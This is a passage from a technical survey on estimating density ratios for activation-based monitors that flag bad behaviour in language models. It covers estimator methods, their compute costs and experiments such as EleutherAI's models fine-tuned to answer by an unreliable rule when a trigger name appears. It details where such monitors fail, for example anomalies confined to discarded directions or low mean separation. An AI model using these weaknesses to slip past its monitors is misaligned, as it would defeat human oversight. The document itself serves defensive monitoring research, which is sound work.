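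The result assumes that both densities, their ratio and the ratio's derivatives are bounded near the point. It also assumes that the reference density stays above a fixed positive level on a sizable fraction of every small neighbourhood of the point. This last condition fails for a kind of bad activation that ordinary use never produces. The ratio is then undefined, though such an activation is the easiest kind to flag.

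A developer can get a faster rate by assuming the ratio has a simpler form. Sugiyama and colleagues proved in their 2008 paper that KLIEP's error falls in proportion to $n^{-1/2}$ in any dimension when the basis functions are fixed in advance. But the fit then converges to the best function the basis can represent, which may be far from the true ratio. Their proof also assumes fixed bounds on the ratio, which fail in the 4,096-dimension example, where typical values run from about $10^{-9}$ to $10^{9}$.

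High dimension and a large distance between the distributions can also combine to increase the estimation error. Kitazawa (2024), in *Bounds on Lp Errors in Density Ratio Estimation via f-Divergence Loss Functions*, studied estimators with limited slope, trained with a broad family of losses that includes KLIEP's. On a bounded region where both densities are positive and the log-ratio has limited slope, the error shrinks only as $N^{-1/d}$. The lower bound on the root-mean-square error also contains a factor of $e^{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, which is about 28,000 when the KL divergence is 20.48 nats.

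The average absolute error lacks this factor, which arises in the root-mean-square error because squaring gives most of the weight to the rare, enormous ratios. Consistent with this, in Kitazawa's five-dimensional simulations, the root-mean-square error grew steeply and the average absolute error only mildly as the KL divergence rose from 1 to 14 nats. With the divergence fixed at 3 nats, both errors grew as the dimension rose from 50 to 200.

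### Samples that separate by chance

High dimension also makes a perfect training result uninformative. The earlier guarantee of separation, up to about one point per dimension, holds for any labels. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, recount a result by Cover from the 1960s that if each label is a coin toss, a linear boundary almost certainly exists below about two points per dimension and almost certainly doesn't above that. For activations with 4,096 entries, the threshold is 8,192 activations, and with fewer than that a probe can separate two random halves of the same ordinary traffic without error.

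Candès and Sur extended the result to unequal classes and to labels that depend on the data, for normally distributed inputs. Monitors usually have few bad examples, which makes chance separation more likely. If 10% of the labels are "bad" but still assigned at random, the change occurs at about 16,000 activations under their formula. At 1%, it occurs at about 79,000, of which 790 would be labelled bad. A real difference between the classes raises these numbers further.

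Unregularised logistic regression has no finite solution on such data, so the training settings determine the size of the ratios. The fitted direction may still rank new activations well, but this can only be checked on held-out data.

### Correlated entries and outliers

The entries of real activations are not independent, and even slight correlation can make the two samples in the example much harder to tell apart. When both samples have the same covariance $\Sigma$ and their means differ by $\delta$, the KL divergence is $\tfrac12\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta$. If every pair of entries has a correlation of 0.01 in both samples, the KL divergence falls from 20.5 to 0.49 nats, and the best possible AUROC falls to 0.76. The entries now tend to rise and fall together in ordinary use, so a small rise in all of them is no longer unusual. If half the entries instead shift by 0.1 and the other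 half by −0.1, the KL divergence is 20.7 nats. The separation between two sets of activations therefore depends on how much ordinary activations already vary in the direction of the difference.

Measured activations vary much more along some directions than others. One summary of this unevenness is the participation ratio, $(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2/\sum_i\lambda_i^2$, where the $\lambda_i$ are the variances along the principal directions. It would be 4,096 in the independent example. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) reports values of 113, 23 and 31 at the final layer for models from the Pythia and Qwen families, measured on 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text.

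Estimating the ratio along only the few dozen directions with the most variance can discard information that a monitor needs. In all six models that the paper examined, the later computation depended on 70–90% of the full width. In a steering test, pushing activations along the eight highest-variance directions changed the output a fifth as much as pushing along random ones. A small shift along a low-variance direction also adds more to the KL divergence than the same shift along a high-variance one.

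A few entries in an activation vector are extreme. In *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), the largest activation values reached about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In models with very large values in the middle layers, one or two directions accounted for 50–90% of the variance in those layers, while in models without them it took hundreds. These outliers typically sit in fixed entries at the first token of the input. They are hard to remove by changing the architecture. In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026), small models had a separate, protected channel for the answer, and the outliers reappeared inside that channel.

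Such an entry can dominate a distance. A difference of 8,000 in one entry adds 64 million to a squared distance, compared with 8,192 from all 4,096 unit-variance entries together. A few high-variance entries can also dominate cosine similarity, as *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) notes. However, the same paper describes the outliers as nearly constant, and a constant cancels in the difference between two activations that both contain it. Leaving out the first token and rescaling each entry should therefore remove much of the problem. The scale of the entries doesn't affect an unregularised linear probe, but it does affect one trained with a penalty on large weights.

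### Intrinsic dimension

Activations may also lie close to a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Its intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe a position on the surface locally, and researchers estimate it from distances between near neighbours. The estimates are strikingly low:

| Source | Width of the activations | Estimated intrinsic dimension |
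|---|---|---|
| *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026), six models | 768–2,048 | about 19–22 at the peak layer |
| *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) | 768–4,096 | about 5–38 |

*Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) found the same pattern with 50,000 Wikipedia passages. In models more than 3,500 entries wide, the intrinsic dimension was always orders of magnitude below the width, and it peaked in the middle layers.

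An estimator that adapts to the surface could in principle face a 20-dimensional problem instead of a 4,096-dimensional one. Izbicki, Lee and Schafer (2014) built such an estimator in *High-Dimensional Density Ratio Estimation with Extensions to Approximate Likelihood Computation*. It expands the ratio in functions that follow the shape of the reference data, and its error rate depends on how fast the kernel's eigenvalues decay, not explicitly on the number of dimensions. They tested it on three collections of 400-pixel images generated from two or three underlying parameters. It had a lower loss than least-squares and kernel density methods on all three, even when those methods first reduced the images to their main directions of variance, but it did worst on a two-dimensional problem.

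This is encouraging, but even in twenty dimensions, cutting the squared error tenfold takes a million times as much data at the rate given above with $\beta = 2$. Activations also seem to have far more underlying parameters than the images had. And bad cases may lie off a surface fitted to activations from ordinary use, where the estimator has no reference data and the ratio may not exist.

### Tokens from the same text

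All the sample sizes so far assume independent samples. A developer who records the activation at every token of 1,000 conversations, each 100 tokens long, has 100,000 activations but far less information than 100,000 independent samples would provide. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) points out that in a language model that generates text from left to right, each layer computes a token's activation from the previous layer's activations at that token and all earlier ones. Tokens in one conversation also share a topic, a format and a user.

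If some feature of the activations has a correlation of $c$ between any two tokens of a conversation, then $m$ tokens determine its average as precisely as

$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)c}$$

independent ones would. With $c = 0.2$, 100 tokens are worth 4.8, and the 100,000 activations are worth about 4,800. Longer conversations hardly help, because even an endless one is worth only $1/c = 5$ independent tokens. More conversations do.

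*How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) measures dependence between token positions by an effective rank, $\exp(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the share of the total covariance along the $i$-th principal direction across positions. The effective rank can't replace the effective sample size, because in the example with $c = 0.2$ it is about 63, while the 100 tokens determine the average no more precisely than five independent ones would.

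Dependence between tokens can also inflate test results. If tokens from one conversation appear in both the training and the held-out data, a flexible estimator can score well by fitting features of the conversation instead of the behaviour. Developers should therefore split their data by conversation, or keep only one activation from each, such as the one at the last token.

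## Methods for distributions that lie far apart

When comparison and reference activations lie more than about 20 nats apart, a single classifier may rank them well but still give unreliable ratio values. Researchers have tried two types of remedies. One places intermediate distributions between the two samples, so that no single comparison spans the whole gap. The other converts each activation to a different, usually smaller, representation before estimating the ratio.

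### Telescoping estimation

Rhodes and colleagues bridge the gap with a chain of distributions. Call the reference density $p_0$ and the comparison density $p_m$, and choose densities $p_1,\dots,p_{m-1}$ in between. Then

$$r(x)=\frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)}\cdot\frac{p_2(x)}{p_1(x)}\cdots\frac{p_m(x)}{p_{m-1}(x)}.$$

This holds for any intermediate densities that are positive at $x$, because they cancel. The method is called telescoping density-ratio estimation after this product.

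To make the intermediate samples, a developer pairs a random comparison activation $y$ with a random reference activation $x$ and blends them into $\alpha_k\,y+\sqrt{1-\alpha_k^2}\;x$, with $\alpha_k$ rising from 0 to 1 along the chain. The squared coefficients add up to 1, so the variance of each entry stays constant along the chain if that entry has the same variance in the comparison and reference samples. The developer trains one classifier with logistic loss on each pair of neighbouring sets. The estimate for a new activation is the sum of the log-ratios from all $m$ classifiers.

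In the earlier example with 4,096 independent entries, the best score $s$ has mean 0 for ordinary cases and 6.4 for bad ones, and the KL divergence is 20.48 nats. With three evenly spaced intermediate sets, neighbours are 1.6 standard deviations apart, and the KL divergence between them is only 1.28 nats. Even the best classifier would misclassify about a fifth of the samples in each neighbouring pair, and these errors let the data determine the classifier's slope. The four log-ratios are $1.6s-1.28$, $1.6s-3.84$, $1.6s-6.40$ and $1.6s-8.96$, which add up to the correct $6.4s-20.48$.

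In the one-dimensional toy experiment from the previous section, telescoping with 100 samples gave a better estimate than a single classifier with 100,000. In 320 dimensions, it recovered a KL divergence of about 80 nats. The classifiers in both tests were quadratic functions, which is exactly the right form for those pairs of Gaussians, but nobody knows the right form for activations.

### Weak points of the chain

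Each classifier is trained on two neighbouring sets but has to score every input. For a typical bad case in the example, at $s=6.4$, the four log-ratios are 8.96, 6.40, 3.84 and 1.28. The largest comes from the classifier that separates ordinary activations from the first blend, although the bad case lies 4.8 standard deviations above the mean of the nearest set in that classifier's training data. A straight line happens to extrapolate correctly here. A more flexible classifier could curve the wrong way that far from its training data, which would contain no examples there to correct it.

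Rhodes and colleagues pointed out this mismatch but did not find it a problem in their experiments. In *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023), which Rhodes co-wrote, Srivastava, Han and colleagues found a case where it was a problem. They placed three intermediate sets between normal distributions with means −1 and 1 and standard deviations 0.1 and 0.2. All four classifiers were accurate on their own training distributions but not on samples from the two original distributions, so the product of their estimated ratios was also wrong.

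Errors also add up along the chain. If each of ten log-ratios is 0.3 nats too high, the final ratio is 20 times too large. If the errors are independent and typically 0.3 nats in size, the final ratio is typically off by a factor of about 2.6. Adding steps makes each comparison easier to learn but adds more errors to the sum.

Blending also does not make up for a shortage of activations. Suppose a developer has 2,000 reference activations and 2,000 comparison activations, each with 4,096 entries. Unless these activations happen to be linearly dependent, some weight vector $w$ gives $w^\top x=0$ for every reference activation and $w^\top y=1$ for every comparison activation. This $w$ gives every blend at step $k$ a score of exactly $\alpha_k$, so a linear boundary perfectly separates neighbouring sets, however many blends the developer makes. The size of the ratios is therefore as undetermined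 at each step as it was for the original pair. The 320-dimensional test used 100,000 samples, or about 300 per dimension. At the same proportion, activations with 4,096 entries would require 1.3 million samples.

### One classifier with extra classes

Srivastava and colleagues replaced the chain with a single classifier that has $K+2$ classes: the comparison sample, the reference sample and $K$ auxiliary samples. It computes a score $h_c(x)$ for each class $c$ and turns the scores into probabilities in proportion to $e^{h_c(x)}$. With equal class sizes, the estimate is

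$$\log\hat r(x)=h_p(x)-h_q(x).$$

At the optimum, the probability of each class is its density divided by the sum of all the densities. This sum cancels in the difference between two scores. All the scores are trained on all $K+2$ samples together, so the whole classifier has relevant training data for a new activation if it resembles any of those samples. The auxiliary samples have to overlap both of the original ones. They can be blends of the original two, including some that extend beyond them and so surround them, or draws from a distribution with very heavy tails.

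The table gives the KL divergences that Srivastava and colleagues obtained by averaging estimated log-ratios over the comparison distribution. The last column shows results for a method based on invertible maps, described below.

| Dimensions | True KL (nats) | Single classifier | Telescoping | Multinomial | Flow features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 22 | 136 | 203 | 15 |
| 40 | 20 | 11 | 15 | 19 | 15 |
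| 40 | 100 | 29 | 34 | 120 | 14 |
| 160 | 40 | 21 | 34 | 39 | 13 |
| 160 | 136 | 25 | 69 | 134 | 14 |
| 320 | 80 | 23 | 73 | 88 | 9 |
| 320 | 240 | 25 | 100 | 217 | 11 |

The multinomial method's estimates were closest to the true values in every row except the one with 320 dimensions and 80 nats, where telescoping was slightly closer. It used at most five auxiliary samples in the high-dimensional tests, while telescoping used up to 15. Its estimates also stayed within about 10% of the true values for heavier-tailed Student distributions in 160 or 320 dimensions, where the quadratic scores no longer had exactly the right form.

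A 10% error in the KL divergence still means a huge error in the ratio. In the last row, the average log-ratio is 23 nats too low, so a typical ratio is several billion times too small. That may not matter for a clearly bad case, because $e^{217}$ and $e^{240}$ would both overwhelm any realistic prior odds. An alarm depends more on the ratios of the most unusual ordinary activations, which lie near the threshold, and an average over comparison examples doesn't measure those.

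Results also depend on the details of each experiment. Rhodes and colleagues used telescoping to learn representations of grids of handwritten characters, and a linear classifier on these representations identified the characters with more than 97% accuracy. When Srivastava and colleagues repeated the task, telescoping reached at most 91% with four characters per grid and 85% with nine, while their own multinomial method reached nearly 100%. They caution that their method has no guaranteed error bound and that its performance depends heavily on the choice of auxiliary samples.

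### Time scores

Choi, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Density Ratio Estimation via Infinitesimal Classification*, let the number of steps in the chain go to infinity. The intermediate densities become a continuous path $p_t$, from the reference at $t=0$ to the comparison at $t=1$, and the sum of log-ratios becomes an integral:

$$\log r(x)=\int_0^1 \frac{\partial}{\partial t}\log p_t(x)\,dt.$$

The quantity inside the integral is the time score, the rate at which the log-density at $x$ changes along the path. One neural network learns it for all values of $t$. To score a new activation, a numerical solver holds $x$ fixed, evaluates the network at many values of $t$ and adds up the results.

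If the blends in the 4,096-entry example move steadily from ordinary to bad, the time score is $6.4(s-6.4t)$. For a typical bad case it falls from 41 at $t=0$ to zero at $t=1$, and its average is the correct 20.48. Evaluating it at the end of each of ten equal intervals gives 18.4, which makes the ratio almost eight times too small. A hundred intervals bring the error down to 19%. (Midpoints would be exact here, but only because this time score falls in a straight line.)

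The true time score is unknown, so the network cannot be trained on it directly. Choi and colleagues used integration by parts to derive a loss that needs only samples, but this loss includes the network's derivative with respect to $t$, which slows training. In 40 to 320 dimensions, their estimates matched the true values, up to about 80 nats. Training took longer to converge when the distributions were further apart.

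Yu, Klami and colleagues (2025), in *Density Ratio Estimation with Conditional Probability Paths*, found a simpler training target. Suppose the reference is a standard normal distribution, and consider only the blends that contain a particular comparison example $z$. They are normally distributed with mean $\alpha_t z$ and variance $1-\alpha_t^2$, so their time score has an explicit formula. Averaging it over all the examples that could have produced $x$ gives the time score of the full path:

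$$\frac{\partial}{\partial t}\log p_t(x)=\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial}{\partial t}\log p_t(x\mid z)\;\Big|\;x\right].$$

A network trained by least squares to predict the explicit formula therefore learns the time score. One version predicts a term for each coordinate and adds the terms up. On images of handwritten digits, a training step for this version took 58 milliseconds, compared with 347 for the older loss, and the fit was at least as good. A simpler version, which predicts only the total, essentially could not be trained on the digits. In 320 dimensions, both versions and the older method eventually found the right divergence, but the coordinate version needed far fewer steps.

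Reference activations are not normally distributed, so a monitor would need a different path. Yu and colleagues used one for a pair of Gaussian mixtures and got accuracy competitive with the older method. They also proved a bound on the error when the network $g(x,t)$ estimates the time score and the solver uses $K$ evaluations. If $\hat p$ is the comparison density implied by the estimated ratio, then

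$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\hat p)^2\;\le\;\frac{\mathbb{E}_p[L(x)^2]}{2K^2}+2\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\tfrac{\partial}{\partial t}\log p_t(x)-g(x,t)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $L(x)$ limits how fast the true time score changes with $t$, and the last average runs over comparison examples and evaluation times. More evaluations shrink only the first term. The second depends on how well the network has learned.

That second term can be large for the same reason that telescoping fails. Near $t=0$ the network was trained only on nearly ordinary activations, but computing the integral means evaluating it there on bad cases too. Choi and colleagues also tried moving $x$ along with $t$, to keep the solver where there is training data. The network must then also learn how the density changes with $x$. This method gave the most accurate ratios in a two-dimensional test where half the inputs had shifted since training.

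### Stein displacement fields

*Density Ratio Estimation with Stein Displacement Fields* describes the difference between two distributions as a movement. A vector field $v(x)$ gives the direction and distance in which to move each reference point so that the reference becomes more like the comparison distribution. The model for the log-ratio is

$$\log r(x)=-\big(\nabla\log q(x)^\top v(x)+\nabla\!\cdot v(x)\big)+\text{constant}.$$

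In the 4,096-entry example, $\nabla\log q(x)=-x$, and the correct field is a constant shift of 0.1 in every entry. The formula then gives 0.1 times the sum of the entries, which is $6.4s$, the correct value. Such a field would be useful in a monitor because it would show how ordinary activations would have to change to resemble bad ones.

Fitting the field is a convex problem if $v$ is linear in its parameters. It requires comparison samples and the gradient of the reference log-density, $\nabla\log q$, but no reference samples. This gradient is unknown for activations, so a developer would first have to fit a density model to ordinary traffic, which would remove much of the advantage of estimating the ratio directly.

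A single fit also suffers from the density-chasm problem. The loss averages the exponential of the bracket above over comparison samples. In the example, this is the average of $e^{-6.4s}$ over bad cases, which depends almost entirely on the roughly one in 13 billion that lie near $s=0$. The remedy is to move the reference a short way along the field, fit again and repeat. The paper used this method to correct a statistical simulation model. Before the correction, a classifier could tell the model's output from the target with 72% accuracy. Afterwards, accuracy fell to 52%, where 50% is chance. Other tests separated mixed signals in three to five dimensions. According to the paper, very flexible fields can make the estimate unstable in high dimensions.

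### Invertible maps and lossy summaries

Changing the representation of an activation leaves the density ratio intact if the change can be undone. Let $f$ be a smooth invertible map. It stretches or squeezes the space around $x$ by some factor, so it divides both densities there by the same number, and this number cancels:

$$\frac{p_f(f(x))}{q_f(f(x))}=\frac{p(x)/|\det J(x)|}{q(x)/|\det J(x)|}=r(x),$$

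where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $f$. Choi, Liao and Ermon (2021), in *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation*, used this to bring distant samples together. They trained a normalizing flow, an invertible neural network, to map the two samples combined onto a standard normal distribution, then estimated the ratio between the mapped samples.

The flow moves the points closer together but leaves the KL divergence unchanged, because the divergence is the average log-ratio and an invertible map doesn't change any ratio. Srivastava and colleagues made this objection, and their results support it. In the table above, flow features did worse than a plain classifier in six of seven rows. The flow did help in the original paper's two-dimensional demonstration, but the Gaussians there were only 9 nats apart. An invertible map can still help a particular estimator, as rescaling helps methods based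 on distances.

A map that discards information can reduce the divergence. If $u$ is a summary of $x$, such as a few projections, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\mathrm{KL}(p_u\,\|\,q_u)+\mathbb{E}_{p}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x\mid u)\,\|\,q(x\mid u)\big)\big].$$

The last term is never negative, so a summary cannot raise the divergence. The ratio becomes easier to estimate because the summary discards some of the evidence. In the 4,096-entry example, keeping 400 entries leaves a divergence of 2 nats. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, the best possible monitor then catches 13.8% of bad cases, compared with 99.95% when it uses all the entries. A new kind of anomaly that changes only the other 3,696 entries does not affect the summary, so the monitor flags it no more often than harmless traffic.

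The sum of all the entries, by contrast, is a single number that keeps the full 20.48 nats. This makes estimating the ratio a one-dimensional problem, but the density chasm remains, so a developer might still need to bridge it. Such a summary is also specific to the bad cases the developer used to find it.

Compressing the data with a generic method before estimating the ratio can make the estimate better or worse. Izbicki and colleagues reduced 400-pixel images to their directions of highest variance before applying a least-squares method. This raised the average likelihood of the correct parameters from 1.72 to 2.55 for pictures of edges, but lowered it from 1.83 to 1.08 for rotated and shifted pictures.

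### Projection pursuit and spectral series

Projection pursuit looks at the data along one direction at a time but doesn't commit to a small set of directions in advance. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Projection Pursuit Density Ratio Estimation*, model the ratio as a product of one-dimensional functions:

$$\hat r(x)=\prod_{k=1}^{K} f_k(a_k^\top x).$$

Each round of training searches for the direction $a_k$ and the curve $f_k$ that most reduce the squared error when multiplied into the current estimate. Training stops when the error on held-out data stops falling. For a new activation, the monitor computes $K$ projections, looks up the value of each curve at its projection and multiplies these values. With a single direction and an exponential curve, the monitor is a linear probe.

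The main benchmark used pairs of 20-dimensional Gaussian vectors. It compared a joint distribution in which matching entries had a correlation of 0.8 with one in which the two vectors were independent. The true KL divergence between these distributions is 10.2 nats. With 5,000 samples, projection pursuit missed it by 2.97 nats on average, a classifier by 7.2 and uLSIF by 10.2, so uLSIF detected almost none of the difference. With 10-dimensional vectors and a true divergence of 5.1 nats, projection pursuit was off by 0.27.

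The method may do worse on the larger test because an exact answer there takes 40 directions. The log-ratio depends on both the sum and the difference of each correlated pair. Each round also builds on earlier estimates, so errors carry over, and the error bound that Wang and colleagues prove grows accordingly. Both tests are well below 20 nats, so they show that the method handles many dimensions but not that it can cross a density chasm.

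The spectral series of Izbicki and colleagues, which adapts to the shape of the reference data, expands the ratio as

$$\hat r(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{J}\hat\beta_j\,\hat\psi_j(x),$$

with negative values set to zero. The functions $\hat\psi_j$ come from the matrix of kernel similarities between reference points. They are uncorrelated with one another over the reference data, so each coefficient $\hat\beta_j$ is simply the average of $\hat\psi_j$ over the comparison sample, and adding another term leaves the earlier ones unchanged. On galaxy data with ten measurements per galaxy, the method had a lower loss than KLIEP and uLSIF. Its 400-pixel image tests had no known KL divergence to compare with.

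To score a new activation, the method computes the activation's similarity to every reference activation. Like the Gaussian kernel models described earlier, it gives a ratio near zero to an activation far from all of them, so it scores the most unusual inputs as ordinary.

### Cost for every token

Telescoping trains many classifiers, but if they are linear, the developer can combine them into one before runtime by adding up their weights, because the sum of their log-ratios is also linear. In the multinomial method, the difference between two linear scores likewise reduces to one linear function, and the auxiliary classes are not needed after training. The table shows the approximate computation for one activation with 4,096 entries, again compared with a seven-billion-parameter model's computation per token.

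| Method | Multiplications | Share of the model's own |
|---|---|---|
| Telescoping or multinomial, linear scores | 4,096 | under 0.0001% |
| Projection pursuit, 40 directions | 164,000 | 0.002% |
| Telescoping or multinomial, quadratic scores | 17 million | 0.2% |
| Spectral series, 10,000 reference activations | 41 million | 0.6% |
| Time scores, 50 evaluations | 260 million | 3.7% |

The time-score row is for a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units. Running such a monitor at each of 30 layers would take more computation than running the language model itself, although reusing the first hidden layer's work between evaluations would cut the monitor's computation by more than three quarters. Time scores are therefore better suited to checking activations already flagged by a monitor that needs less computation. Normalizing flows also have to pass all 4,096 entries through several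 neural network layers. The other methods need little enough computation to run on every token at one layer.

None of the papers that introduced these methods reports a test on language-model activations. Developers so far have little reason to prefer these methods to a regularised linear probe for a tripwire that only has to rank activations and apply a threshold. A developer who needs the ratio's value could start with the linear multinomial version, which takes no more compute to run than a probe, and check its estimates on held-out activations near the threshold.

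## Experiments on language-model activations

Experiments on language-model activations rarely estimate a density ratio. Most either fit one distribution to ordinary activations and flag those far from it, or train a probe on labelled harmful and harmless examples. The main exception is a Gaussian likelihood ratio that EleutherAI tested on models trained to answer some questions badly.

### The "quirky" models

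In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer as well as they could when a question mentioned a character with one of 16 "Alice-like" names, and to follow a fixed but unreliable rule when the character had one of 16 "Bob-like" names. The detectors' task was to identify from the activations which way the model was answering.

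The trusted set contained only Alice questions from the easiest quarter, with four of the names. The test set contained Alice and Bob questions from the hardest quarter, with twelve other names of each kind. The extra names prevent a detector from relying on the word "Alice". EleutherAI reported an average AUROC of 0.95 for an earlier version with two names. The new names made several tasks much harder.

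Online detectors were fitted only to the trusted activations. Offline detectors also used the unlabeled test activations, as in the live-traffic design described earlier. Anomalies were common in these test sets, so the task was far easier than finding one bad case in 1,000.

| Score | Setting | How it works | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | Offline | Divides the density of a Gaussian fitted to the trusted set by that of one fitted to the test set | A density ratio |
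| Gaussian mixture | Offline | Starts from the same two Gaussians, then repeatedly reassigns test points between them and refits | Two densities |
| Quantum entropy | Offline | Measures distance from the trusted mean, with extra weight on directions where the test set varies more than the trusted set | No density or ratio, but it uses both samples |
| Mahalanobis distance | Online | Measures distance from the trusted mean, rescaled by the trusted covariance | One distribution |
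| Local outlier factor | Online | Compares how thinly trusted points lie around a test point with how thinly they lie around its neighbours | One distribution |

### Results by task and layer

The likelihood ratio did about as well as Mahalanobis distance, even though it could learn from the test activations. Johnston and colleagues' results over nine tasks on Mistral, with all layers weighted equally, average 0.750 for the likelihood ratio, 0.757 for Mahalanobis distance, 0.749 for the local outlier factor and 0.806 for quantum entropy. Refining the two Gaussians as a mixture changed each task's average by at most 0.006.

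The table gives AUROC for seven of the tasks. The single layers are those the study lists as best for each method. An operator could not have identified them without labelled anomalies.

| Task | Mistral, likelihood ratio, average over layers | Mistral, likelihood ratio, layer 19 | Mistral, Mahalanobis, layer 25 | Llama, Mahalanobis, layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.879 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
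| Multiplication | 0.861 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.984 |
| City populations | 0.746 | 0.955 | 0.947 | 0.621 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.838 | 0.980 | 0.796 | 0.616 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.534 | 0.501 | 0.726 | 0.531 |
| Sentiment | 0.642 | 0.806 | 0.718 | 0.503 |
| Science questions | 0.465 | 0.396 | 0.384 | 0.517 |

This likelihood ratio is computed by estimating two densities and dividing them, which an earlier section advised against. The trusted sets were small compared with the number of entries in an activation, so Johnston and colleagues first projected the data onto the directions in which trusted activations vary. This discards any direction in which only the anomalies vary. Another problem is that the second Gaussian is used to score the same points it was fitted to. If there are barely more test points than dimensions, every test point lies at almost the same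 distance from that Gaussian's mean. The ratio then ranks points almost exactly as Mahalanobis distance does, which may be why the two methods did equally well.

On the science questions, several detectors did worse than chance because the trusted set didn't match ordinary use. Over 99% of the easy questions had the answer "true" and over 99% of the hard ones had the answer "false", so ordinary test activations differed from trusted ones for a reason unrelated to Bob.

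On Mistral, quantum entropy with scores combined across layers detected Bob almost as well when his rule gave the correct answer (0.926) as when it did not (0.964). It must therefore have responded to the character or the method of answering rather than to wrong answers. That could be useful, since a check on the output alone would miss a faulty method that happens to give the right answer.

### Why detection failed on Llama

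Llama never properly learned Bob's rule on the hemisphere, sentence and science tasks, so the low detection scores there are weak evidence of how well the detectors work. It did learn the rule on the city population and sentiment tasks, but detection was still poor. EleutherAI called the results discouraging and gave the work lower priority.

The detectors' success depended closely on how far apart the two kinds of activation lay. Johnston and colleagues measured this by

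$$S = \frac{\lVert\mu_{\text{Alice}}-\mu_{\text{Bob}}\rVert^2}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)},$$

where $\mu_{\text{Alice}}$ and $\mu_{\text{Bob}}$ are the two mean activations and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of both classes together. No detector did well where $S$ was below 0.01, and few did badly where it was above 0.1.

Activations can hold enough information for detection even when $S$ is low. In the earlier example with 4,096 independent entries, $S$ is only about 0.01, but the correct ratio ranks activations almost perfectly, while distance from the ordinary mean ranks them poorly. The Llama results are therefore evidence against detectors based on distance. A ratio estimated from labelled examples of Bob might have done much better.

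EleutherAI also tried a more elaborate description of ordinary activations, using a normalizing flow trained on the original Llama model to map activations to independent Laplace variables. Scoring by the flow's own density gave an average AUROC of 0.581. Mahalanobis distance gave 0.737 on the transformed activations and 0.741 on the raw ones, and the two results were close on each task when both used the same layer. The flow density and Mahalanobis distance each fit only one distribution. This was a weak test of what a flow can do, because the flow was not trained on the trusted set.

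### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Ren and colleagues compared ordinary text with general web text, the background, using a score usually called relative Mahalanobis distance. The score is the squared distance from ordinary activations minus the squared distance from background activations, so it estimates a density ratio.

Relative Mahalanobis distance improved the detection of unfamiliar news articles, but it has done poorly at detecting bad behaviour. Johnston and colleagues dropped a simplified version after plain Mahalanobis distance did better in early tests. Ganguly and colleagues used relative Mahalanobis distance as a baseline on text embeddings. Its AUROC was between 0.56 and 0.65 on six collections of toxic text and below 0.5 on six collections of harmful or adversarial requests. A threshold that caught 95% of the harmful texts would have flagged about 97% or more of the safe ones.

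Subtracting the distance from the background data can make an anomaly look ordinary. Suppose ordinary activations have mean 0, background activations have mean 5, and both have standard deviation 1. An anomaly at −4 has a squared distance of 16 from the ordinary data and 81 from the background, so its score is 16 − 81 = −65. An activation at the ordinary mean scores −25, which is higher and so more suspicious.

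Dividing by a background model's likelihood can also cancel the signal. *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (2021) compared Mahalanobis distance on transformer embeddings with a likelihood ratio whose background model was trained on noisy copies of the ordinary text. Mahalanobis distance on a fine-tuned RoBERTa model did best on every data set. The paper suggests that the background model can still learn the meaning of the text, so the division removes that information from the score.

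Known bad cases make a more relevant second sample than general text. At each of eight layers, *TrajGuard* (2026) reduces the activations to a few directions of high variance, then fits one Gaussian to the benign activations and another to the malicious ones. The difference between an activation's squared distances to the two Gaussians ranks activations in the same order as the ratio in the Neyman–Pearson lemma, if the reduced activations are Gaussian.

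### Trust the Typical

Trust the Typical, by Ganguly and colleagues, has the strongest published results without harmful training examples, but it doesn't use the monitored model's activations. It passes each prompt through three text encoders and computes four features from the prompt's nearest neighbours under each encoder. It then fits one distribution to the resulting 12 numbers, using about 40,000 safe prompts.

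One of these features is nearly a density ratio, although Ganguly and colleagues don't present it as one. Draw a ball around a prompt that is just large enough to hold its $k$ nearest neighbours among $n$ test prompts, and count the reference prompts inside it. If $c$ of the $m$ reference prompts fall in the ball, then

$$\frac{c/m}{k/n}$$

estimates the reference density divided by the test density. The feature is $c/m$, which differs from this only by a constant.

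The value therefore depends on which other prompts are in the batch. In a benchmark with thousands of similar harmful prompts, the nearest neighbours of a harmful prompt are other harmful prompts, so the ball is small and contains few safe prompts. If there is only one harmful prompt among 10,000 ordinary ones, its nearest neighbours are ordinary, so the ball extends into the region where ordinary prompts lie and the estimated ratio is close to 1. Two of the four features don't use the test batch, so the system could still work on rare anomalies, but its benchmark results may overstate how well it detects them.

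On OffensEval, a collection of offensive posts, the better version had an AUROC of 0.994 and flagged 2.0% of safe prompts when it caught 95% of the offensive ones. It did much worse where harmful requests look like ordinary ones, flagging 58.5% of safe prompts on HarmBench and 87.6% on XSTest at the same detection rate. Even a 2% false positive rate is far too high for a tripwire. Checking the output every 20 tokens slowed generation by 1.5% to 6%.

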